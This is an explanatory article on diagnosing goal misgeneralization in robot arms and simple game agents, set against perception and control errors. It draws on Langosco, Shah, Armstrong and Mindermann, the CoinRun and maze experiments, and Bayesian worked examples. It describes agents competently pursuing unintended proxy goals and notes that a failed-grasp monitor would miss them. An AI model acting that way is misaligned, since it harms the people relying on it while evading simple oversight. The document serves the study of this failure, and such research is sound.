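# Telling robot goal misgeneralization apart from perception and control errors

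## Three reasons a robot reaches for the wrong object

Some robot arms are controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and a typed or spoken request in ordinary language into movements. Such a robot sometimes makes a smooth, complete movement on an object nobody asked for. It may have been pursuing a target other than the intended one, it may have misperceived the scene, or its movement may have missed. AI safety researchers call the first of these goal misgeneralization, and they worry about it more than about perception or control errors. A few seconds of video are rarely enough to tell which of the three happened.

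Suppose a red mug and a blue mug are on a table. Someone tells a robot arm to pick up the red mug, and it lifts the blue one.

The network may have learned the wrong goal. If the people who recorded the training examples nearly always picked up the blue mug at this table, a network could do well in training by reaching for the blue mug without using the colour word. When someone then asks for the red mug, the robot perceives both mugs correctly and moves well, but takes the blue one.

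A perception error could produce the same video. Under a tinted lamp, the network may classify the blue mug as red, or it may locate the red mug a hand's width too far left, where the blue one stands. The robot has the right goal, but the error in identity or position sends its arm to the wrong place. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a real case, in a system where a separate matching step marks the user's own object in the camera image before the arm moves. When that step marked a look-alike, the arm went to the look-alike.

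In a control error, the network selects and locates the right object, but the hand goes to the wrong place or fails to grasp the object. When two mugs are close together, a hand that drifts a few centimetres can close on the wrong handle. A control error can also occur without the robot touching another object. *FIT-MAC* (2026) shows a robot that identified the correct bowl, approached it and then repeatedly failed to grip it.

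Whatever the cause, an attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot acts on a distractor, an object in the scene that the instruction did not ask for. Such failures are common. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve robot-control networks through 13,200 simulated attempts at picking one object from several. In 84.6% of the 9,587 failures, the robot moved a distractor by more than five centimetres. On real robots, *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept familiar scenes unchanged but asked for a different visible object. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 completed the task with the original object in 90.8% of trials and with the requested one in 3.3%.

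Some studies assign a cause to each failure they record. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks much like the mug scene, with a target and two distractors of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. It counts reaching a distractor as a failure to connect the instruction to the scene, and reaching the target without lifting it as a control failure. The control label is reasonable, because the arm reached the right object. Reaching a distractor is not enough evidence for the other label. Li and colleagues concede that, in their own benchmark, acting on the wrong object does not show whether the robot misperceived the candidates or disregarded the instruction.

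### Why the cause matters for the repair

Better cameras, steadier light or more varied training images may fix errors in perceiving colour, and calibration or more grasping practice may fix a hand that drifts off target. These remedies help little when a learned habit leads the network to the blue mug. The network then needs training examples in which following the habit and following the instruction would lead to different objects.

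Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested a repair of this kind. They recorded examples in which the same instruction called for different movements in visibly different layouts, and trained the network on matched pairs. On a real arm, with the number of examples held at 400, success with objects in unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Adding more data of the original kind helped far less. When they increased the training data in simulation from a quarter of the original examples to all of them, the success rate after objects swapped positions or the request changed remained at least 34 percentage points below the rate on familiar tasks.

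The wrong repair can do harm. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine a system that plans by using one learned part to predict the results of actions and another to score them. If the scoring is biased, better prediction makes the system more effective at reaching the wrong result. Likewise, a better gripper would make the habitual arm lift the blue mug more reliably.

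### What the robot has learned

A robot's learned program, called a policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes it essentially as π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I is the current camera images, ℓ is the instruction, and q is the robot's readings of its own state, such as joint angles and gripper opening. The output A is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the arm carries out before the program runs again. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit.

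Such policies usually come from imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements as a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded movements, given the recorded inputs. *Pri4R* (2026) calls this method by its usual name, behaviour cloning. The recordings don't state what the person intended. A demonstration of lifting a blue mug on the left is equally a demonstration of lifting the leftmost object, the blue object or the object nearest the gripper.

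A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a vision-language model further to output robot actions. The original model has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and developers hope that what it learned about "red" and "mug" will help it control the arm. The first VLA, RT-2, appeared in 2023. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Its successor, π0.5, is among the policies that researchers have studied most closely for wrong-object failures.

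In an older robot, an engineer could have looked up what went wrong with the mugs. *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform* (2026) contrasts VLAs with designs in which separate modules handle perception, planning and control. If the perception module lists a red mug at the correct spot and the planner selects the blue one as its target, the error is in the planner. *FIT-MAC* keeps some of this separation. An object detector proposes candidates, a vision-language model picks one, and a controller carries out the grasp. When the instruction asked for the bowl next to the cookie box and the robot took the one next to the ramekin, the record showed that the vision-language model had picked the wrong bowl and the controller had correctly grasped the bowl it was given.

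A policy trained end to end, from images and words straight to movements, offers no such record. Training scores only the movements, so the network can use any internal arrangement that produces the right ones. It doesn't have to represent the target separately from the contents of the table, and neither representation is labeled. Most VLAs also use only current inputs, not images from earlier in the attempt, so they have to recompute any representation of the target each time the program runs, and there is usually no saved plan to inspect. Some designs do write out an intermediate step, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image. An engineer can read this step, but the part of the system that moves the arm may not follow it.

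### A wrong goal, competently pursued

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper uses the term for an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a video-game character dodges obstacles but runs past the coin it was trained to collect. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

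Their agents learned by reinforcement, from a numerical reward for their actions. A robot that learned from demonstrations never received a reward, so the broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits it better. This definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, that its behaviour not fit the intended goal, and that its behaviour fit some other goal. A model is "capable" if a little extra tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. An arm that takes the blue mug because it has never learned to grip anything as wide as the red one therefore does not qualify. Behaviour "fits" a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The network does not have to represent the goal internally or desire it.

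Langosco and colleagues think such a failure may be more dangerous than incompetence. They argue that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas a skilled agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues make the same point with a simulation in which an agent skilfully followed a misleading partner and accumulated penalties. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have left its score near zero.

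Fetching the wrong mug matters little, but the stakes are higher if the table holds a bottle of water and a bottle of bleach. An arm that drops the bottle makes a mess, while an arm that reliably fetches and pours the wrong one does harm every time. Because the second arm doesn't stall or drop anything, a monitor that watches for failed grasps won't detect the problem. The difference in harm is smaller for physical machines than for characters in a game, though, because a clumsy arm can also injure someone.

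### Two cases that do not fit

Binding links a word in the instruction to the right object in the image. A policy might detect a red mug and a blue mug, locate both correctly, process the word "red", and still attach it to the blue mug. The policy has perceived both mugs correctly and is roughly following the request, so neither "perception error" nor "wrong goal" describes the failure well. The vision-language models underneath VLAs are prone to binding errors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) reports that these models keep failing on scenes with several objects, and that recent work traces the failures to features that the model does not reliably tie to the right object. In the paper's tests, training a model to refer to each object by explicit coordinates removed the binding errors.

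In robots the evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues included a task that asks for an object by colour and kind together, and in 14 of 35 attempts the first object touched matched only one of the two. A binding failure would produce half-matches like these, but so would a plain preference for one colour or one kind of object. (Chen and colleagues use the phrase "instruction-action binding" for something else, an instruction that has become tied to a familiar movement.)

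The other case is replayed motion, where a familiar scene triggers a memorised movement that does not track any object. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The policy received only images and the arm's pose, with no instruction. They then placed the cup between the trained positions and measured how closely each movement matched the nearest demonstrations. The policy repeated a neighbouring demonstration almost exactly, whereas a policy that had learned to go to the cup should have blended its demonstrations. It kept repeating demonstrations even when the researchers showed it pictures of a cat or a dog.

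If a policy like that lifted the blue mug, it would be because the movement happens to end where the mug stands. If an orange were there instead, the gripper would close on the orange. Saying that the arm "wanted" the blue mug, or anything else, would add nothing to the description.

He and colleagues link the effect to small training sets and expect it may fade as the sets grow. Langosco and colleagues, however, note that goal misgeneralization requires some variety in training. Without it, agents tend to memorise action sequences instead of learning a flexible skill that an arm could then apply to the wrong object.

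Large VLAs seem to fall somewhere in between. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been, which looks like replay. But when Chen and colleagues both swapped two objects and shifted them, π0.5 adjusted its reach in all nine attempts to follow whichever object was now in the familiar slot, which a fixed recording could not have done. Chen and colleagues call 69% of 381 attempts under altered conditions "retrieval-like" because they resembled familiar behaviour, and the term describes only that resemblance, not its cause.

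### When to speak of a goal

These cases support a cautious rule that an observer should credit a policy with a goal only when its choice of target follows one object or feature across changed situations. A single lift of the blue mug can't show this, so the observer has to swap the mugs, move them, start the arm from another pose, or replace the blue mug with a blue bowl. If the arm goes for the blue mug wherever it stands, the blue mug is a candidate for the goal. If it also goes for the bowl, the colour is a better candidate. If it makes the same sweep to the same spot each time, replay is the simpler explanation. A place can also be a goal, but then the arm should reach it by different routes when the starting point or the obstacles change.

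The rule is only a minimum requirement, because a policy that pursued red objects but misclassified all blue ones as red would also follow the blue mug around the table.

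## Theory: what behaviour alone can reveal

A trajectory records how the arm and the objects moved during one attempt, but not which object the network selected or where it located that object. An observer has to infer both, along with how accurately the arm carried out the choice, and an error in one guess can cancel an error in another.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function, the numerical score that an agent appears to maximise, from the agent's behaviour. Some of the ambiguity in this inference is harmless, since doubling every score leaves the best action unchanged. Some comes from watching the robot in too few situations, and new arrangements of the mugs will remove it as long as the robot reliably gets what it pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a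 further ambiguity that arises when nobody knows how competent the agent is, and more observation may not remove it.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their paper is about inferring people's preferences from their choices, but the mathematics applies equally to a robot, with R as the goal and p as everything that turns the goal into movement.

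The observer in their setting already knows the policy π completely, including what the agent would do in states it has never visited, so further trials could add nothing. Yet for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this.

They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy at all. The table applies them to an arm that lifts the blue mug.

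| Pair | How it produces π | What it implies about the arm |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless | It has no goal and follows a fixed rule |
| (p_g, R_π) | The reward is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the highest immediate reward | Its goal is to make exactly these movements, and it never errs |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | The reward is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward | Its goal is to avoid these movements, and it fails every time |

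Engineers would reject the diagnoses in the last two rows as contrived. The usual basis for rejecting such explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest one that fits.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Any planner-reward pair that explains π can be used to compute π, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that explains π. This holds for programming languages in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, take little code. It can fail in a contrived language that abbreviates the correct pair to a single character.

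A second result is that every sensible explanation of a policy has a reversed version that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then proceeds as p would. If (p, R) explains the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. An arm that skilfully pursues the blue mug thus has the same policy as an arm whose goal is to avoid the mug and whose planning reliably achieves the opposite. Preferring the simpler explanation barely helps to choose between them, since the reversed version adds at most two minus signs.

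Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex still allows a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of all states and another in the rest.

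The paper also claims that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but this claim has weaker support. It is a conjecture, argued from the intricacy of human biases and the extent of people's disagreement about what is rational. An intricate pair may still be the shortest way to generate intricate behaviour, and a robot arm lacks the cultural background that complicates the human case. Simplicity may therefore be more useful for robots than the paper suggests it is for people. But an observer still cannot use it to determine how much of a failure to blame on the goal and how much on the skill.

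According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer who wants to separate an agent's goal from its errors needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, but engineers have some grounds for them when the agent is a robot. They may know that its demonstrations nearly always ended at the blue mug, or that it gripped the red one without trouble last week.

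### Beliefs can stand in for goals

The planner in this framework combines perception with motor skill, but diagnosing the mug failure requires separating them. An example in the paper's appendix shows what happens when beliefs vary too. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Opposite goals, combined with opposite beliefs about who will win, lead to the same call.

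The same exchange is possible with the mug robot. Its policy can be written as k(g, o), where o is the scene as the network registers it, g is the target it derives from the instruction, and k is the skill that turns the two into movement. If the arm handles mugs of either colour alike, swapping red and blue in both g and o leaves its movements unchanged in every scene. Moving the mugs around the table therefore can't distinguish the original policy from the swapped one.

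If a robot lifts the blue mug when asked for the red one, asking it for the blue one can help show why. A robot with a fixed habit of lifting the blue mug will lift it again, whereas a robot that follows instructions but has the colours swapped will lift the red one. Misperception could produce the same choices as the habit only if the network registered blue as red when asked for red, but registered both colours correctly when asked for blue. This is impossible in a system whose colour detector never receives the instruction. A vision-language-action model, however, processes the image and the words together, so an observer has to assume that its colour perception does not depend on the request. That assumption is plausible, but the robot's choice of mug does not establish it.

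An observer with a detailed model of the agent can do better. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) estimated an agent's objective, the noise in its senses and the noise in its movements together. They simulated a reaching task with a two-joint arm, generating 50 trajectories for each of 100 settings of these quantities. Their estimates had a median error of 11%, against 93% for a method with no explicit model of perception.

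They also built a case where a goal and a perceptual limit can produce similar behaviour. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light at one side, and it senses its own position less accurately the further it is from the light. It walks to the light first, then to the target. It might take this detour to find out where it is, or because being near the light is rewarding. The researchers simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with poor perception and no liking for light. Their method recovered values close to the true ones. The method without a model of perception also inferred the target correctly, but attributed the detour to a desire to be on that side of the room. An observer who leaves perceptual error out of the model may therefore mistake its effects for evidence of a goal.

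The method succeeded because the researchers supplied the mathematical form of the agent's cost function, its noise and the physics of its surroundings in advance, leaving only a few numbers to estimate. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when the agent's beliefs have several peaks, as they would if it were undecided between two mugs. They also warn that ambiguous solutions arise as the number of unknowns grows. Nobody has an equally explicit model of a network with billions of parameters.

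In some planning systems, beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate their own intermediate targets and sometimes pursue ones they cannot reach. These agents pursue the wrong target because they have a false belief about what they can reach. Zhao calls this behaviour delusional and corrects it with a component that estimates whether a target is feasible.

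### A formal test for pursuing a goal

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization avoids claims about the inside of the agent. It relies on a test by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device follows an input-output rule, such as "turn right at a wall". An agent acts so as to achieve some goal. The test averages the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices, does the same for many possible agents, and applies Bayes' rule. With equal prior odds, this gives

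P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the average probability under that description.

The test case was a triangle moving through a grid of corridors with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent description. A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device, even though an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid them. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

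The definition by Langosco and colleagues has two conditions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization in a new environment if its reward there is low, and if its trajectories are on average more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. An observer can then rank the candidate goals by

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R),

where τ is the trajectory and P(R) is how plausible goal R was beforehand.

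To check the definition, they wrote rules that generated trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. One rule always took the shortest path to the old goal position after the goal had moved, and the test put its probability of being an agent at 0.9999. Another rule, which moved at random until it crossed a memorised path and then followed that path to the end, scored 0.07. The formula separated the two behaviours as intended, but the researchers had designed them to be distinct, and neither came from a trained network.

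These numbers rest on several assumptions. The method treats every system as either an agent or a device, and the observer has to list the possible goals. In the balloon experiment, a triangle that started towards one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent only when the list allowed changes of goal. The method also assumes that agents choose the best action most of the time and otherwise err at random, so a consistent drift to the left does not fit its model of an agent. The devices in that experiment reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move. The observer could therefore mistake a memorised route straight to a balloon for goal pursuit unless they varied the starting point. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge. A thermostat, for instance, is about equally easy to describe as an agent or as a device.

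For the mug robot, the definition's most serious gap is that it doesn't treat perception separately. Suppose the network registers the blue mug as red and the robot lifts it smoothly. The reward is low, because the person wanted the red mug, and the path fits the goal "reach the blue mug" much better than it fits a simple reactive rule. Both conditions hold, so the definition classifies a perception error as goal misgeneralization. In slides about their paper, Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure when a change in contrast corrupts a game agent's images. That agrees with the definition if the corruption makes the agent blunder. But if the agent moves competently to the wrong object, the definition would classify the failure as goal misgeneralization instead.

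An observer could add agents with mistaken percepts to the mixture, but a blue-seeking agent and a red-seeking agent that sees the two colours swapped would then fit the behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues note that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the cautious wording, describing policies that behave "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal".

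### Whether a policy divides into planner and objective at all

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed rating a system in new situations on two scales, one for whether its capabilities still work and one for whether its objective is still the intended one. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either.

In the discussion that followed, a reader asked whether any failure of capability could also be described as a failure of objective. Another participant offered a counterexample: robots that plan by search. Many of them start from a rough path and improve it in small steps, so a poor starting path can leave them stuck with a bad plan even though an engineer gave them the correct objective. But an observer who assumes that the search works perfectly will infer a different objective, one for which the bad plan is best. The first reader then asked why anyone should keep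 two scales if, as Armstrong and Mindermann had shown, a policy does not divide uniquely into a planner and a reward function.

The reply was that the theorem rules out making the division from behaviour without further assumptions, and that people usually have more evidence than behaviour. They can also experiment, for example by giving the system a little more training or changing its prompt. If brief practice with wide handles fixes the mug robot's failures, lack of skill is a good explanation. This defence is convincing for practical purposes, though it means giving up on inferring the division from the trajectories alone.

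Another commenter on Mikulik's post suggested measuring capability separately by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system until it scored as well on that function, and counting the training steps. More steps would indicate greater competence. But if the inference returns R_π, the reward for making exactly the observed movements, the fresh system learns to copy them, and the count reflects how hard the movements are to imitate.

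The division between goal errors and perception or control errors is easiest to defend when the system has separate parts. Ngo and colleagues imagine a planner in which an engineer could point to the scoring part as the objective. They use it as a source of intuition and want an analysis that also covers policies without such parts. For a robot policy trained end to end, calling a failure a wrong goal may only summarise how the robot behaves across situations and which repairs would work.

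### The two mugs in numbers

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured on a robot, shows how much one trial can establish. Suppose someone asks a robot arm for the red mug, and it makes a smooth, direct grasp of the blue one. Before the trial, a wrong goal, a misperception and a control error were equally likely. A wrong goal and a misperception would each produce such a grasp with probability 0.8, because in both cases the arm moves competently to the place the network has selected. A control error would produce it with probability 0.05, because a hand that misses one mug rarely ends up cleanly grasping another.

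Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total. The priors are equal and cancel, so the probability of a wrong goal is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.05), or 0.485. Next, the experimenter removes the blue mug and repeats the request, and the robot takes the red mug. Suppose the likelihood of this is 0.8 for a wrong goal, 0.3 for misperception and 0.4 for control error.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of lifting blue | After the first trial | Likelihood of then lifting red | After the second trial |
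|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Misperception | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Control error | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The competent grasp in the first trial nearly rules out control error, but it leaves the other two explanations equally probable. Repeating the trial a hundred times in the same scene would not help, because each repeated result has a probability of 0.8 under both explanations. The experimenter can distinguish them only by changing the trial so that its possible outcomes have different probabilities under the two explanations.

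### Which assumptions break the tie

The 0.3 for misperception assumes that the perceptual fault persists and affects the red mug. If the network locates the red mug a hand's width too far left, the arm should close on air once the blue mug is removed, so a successful lift is good evidence against that fault. But if the network registers both mugs as red, removing the blue one leaves only the correct mug to choose. The likelihood under misperception should then also be about 0.8, which again gives a tie at 0.49 each. The same happens if a passing reflection caused the first error and was gone by the second trial.

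The 0.8 for a wrong goal assumes that a robot that usually takes the blue mug will take another when the blue one is missing. A policy that pursued only blue objects might stall or search instead. If it took the red mug with probability 0.1, the same two trials would give misperception a probability of 0.71 and the wrong goal only 0.24. The experimenter therefore has to state what each explanation predicts before running the trial, or they can read the outcome as support for whichever one they prefer.

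A clean lift of the red mug shows that the arm can grip that mug in that position. This rules out inability to grip the red mug as the reason the robot took the blue one, and it supports the claim that the robot was capable of the intended task. The lift is weaker evidence about perception, because a robot can lift the only mug on the table without detecting its colour.

A better check on perception would use a task that the suspected habit does not affect. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly suggest watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Suppose the robot's habit concerns lifting, and its demonstrations of pushing included both colours equally. If it reliably pushes whichever mug someone names, with both mugs present and under the same lamp, it can tell the colours apart in that scene. A misperception could then explain the wrong lift only if the network registered colour differently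 for lifting and pushing. An observer who assumes that it registers colour the same way for both can conclude that the fault lies in how the robot selects its target. The cause could still be a failure to connect the word "red" to the right mug when lifting, a possibility that the three-way calculation omits.

The priors also need evidence. If nearly every lifting demonstration ended at the blue mug, a wrong goal should get more than a third of the initial probability. If the lamp is tinted, misperception should get more than a third. Theory about training can shift the priors as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a wrong goal can persist after training that approximately maximises average reward across environments, but not after training that approximately minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. Behaviour cloning does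 neither, so for most robot arms the record of demonstrations is a better basis for the priors.

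## Experiments with simple simulated agents

Many of the best-studied cases of agents pursuing the wrong target come from small computer games. Researchers can train hundreds of agents on a game, change one object in the picture and run millions of attempts, which isn't practical with a robot arm. The agents discussed here receive an image and choose one of a few moves, such as left or right. They learn by reinforcement, without instructions. They collect an object by touching it, so they make few control errors like those of a gripper, and the main difficulty is telling a wrong goal from a perception error.

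### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally continued past it to the end of the level.

By comparison, Langosco and colleagues count the agent with contrast-corrupted images as a capability failure. Their two categories don't separate perception errors from control errors, so they group an agent that can't make out the obstacles with one that detects them but jumps badly. In CoinRun, they counted a capability failure only when the agent died or got stuck, so they would have counted a perception error as a wrong goal if the agent still ran smoothly to the end of the level.

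Such an error could explain the original result. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. In training the coin was always beside a wall, so the network could have learned to detect a coin only when it was next to one. The agent would run to the right whether it failed to detect a coin away from a wall or detected the coin but had not learned to pursue it.

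Follow-up experiments show where the agents were heading, but not whether they detected the coin. When the end wall let the character pass through, the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases, so its target was not the wall. The training method also produces an estimate of future reward. Across 950 images, this estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This would happen if the network either failed to detect the coin or detected it but gave it no value.

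Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But varied positions teach a network both to detect a coin away from the wall and to pursue it, so the improvement doesn't show what the network had failed to learn.

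*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence, from a similar failure in a maze, that the network registered its intended target. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner. In a middle layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal activity) tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The figure was 11% when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

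The network therefore seems to have detected the cheese, which makes a wrong goal the better explanation when the agent ignored it. Perception may still have played a part. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after the researchers controlled for route length. Mini and colleagues interpret this as a goal that visual closeness activates, but a weaker visual signal from distant cheese could have the same effect.

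Both kinds of error can also occur in one attempt. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, the agent collected every key even when it had more than enough, which fits a goal of collecting keys. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen. It apparently mistook pictures of keys it already held for keys in the maze.

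### A preference for yellow

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than by shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents, tested them in more than 10 million attempts, and traced much of this preference to how the agents detected the line.

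Part of the problem was the image the agent received. The game draws a maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about 50% of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that survived were only one to four coloured pixels. In about half the levels, then, the agent could not have chosen the red line by sight. The original red line also contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line.

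Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences. They drew new objects in pure colours and used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and its training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

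The researchers measured how well an agent navigated separately from which object it chose, by counting its steps. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96. An average near 4 therefore shows that an agent can still navigate, whichever object it reaches. The average can mislead, because an agent that solves most mazes quickly but gets stuck in the rest might average 200 steps, though this rarely happened.

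An agent heading for one object may step on another along the way, so measuring its choice required a baseline for accidental contact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of runs, so they treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. Some agents that had learned to reach a red line reached it first more than 80% of the time when the alternative was a blue or green line. The researchers suspect that these agents mistook the other line for a wall and went around it, which would be a perception error.

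Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline in CoinRun. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they were evidently not completely blind to the moved coin.

### One colour channel at a time

In the simplified mazes, most agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still took the gem, even though the agents differed only in their random seed. Retraining with a new seed could therefore reverse an agent's preference without impairing its ability to navigate.

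The likely reason is how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and training rewards both methods equally. The table shows what each method would detect against a black background, assuming that an agent takes the line if it can detect both a line and a gem.

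| Objects in the maze | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Detects both, takes the line | Detects and takes only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Detects and takes only the gem | Detects both, takes the line |
| Red line and green line | Detects and takes only the red line | Detects and takes only the green line |

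To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both the red and green channels. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. An agent's channel preference accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in its apparent choice between colour and shape (R² = 0.56).

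The colour channels don't fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contains the line, and expected this to remove the ambiguity. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

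### A wrong goal or a perceptual shortcut?

Suppose an agent detects its goal only through the green channel, and it takes the yellow gem instead of the red line. One can call this a wrong goal, because the agent navigates competently to whatever is bright in the green channel, wherever the objects are, and its designer intended something else. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the behaviour goal misgeneralization. One can also call it a perceptual shortcut, because the agent can't detect the red line and goes to the only object it can detect. In that case, its choice doesn't show that it prefers colour to shape.

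An experimenter could test whether the agent detects the red line by putting the line alone in a maze. If the agent reached it in about 4 steps, it could detect red lines, and its earlier choice of the gem would be a preference. If it wandered for about 96 steps, it might be unable to detect the line or merely indifferent to it. Red obstacles could then help tell these two cases apart, because an agent that was only indifferent to red goals should still avoid red obstacles, while one that could not detect red would run into them.

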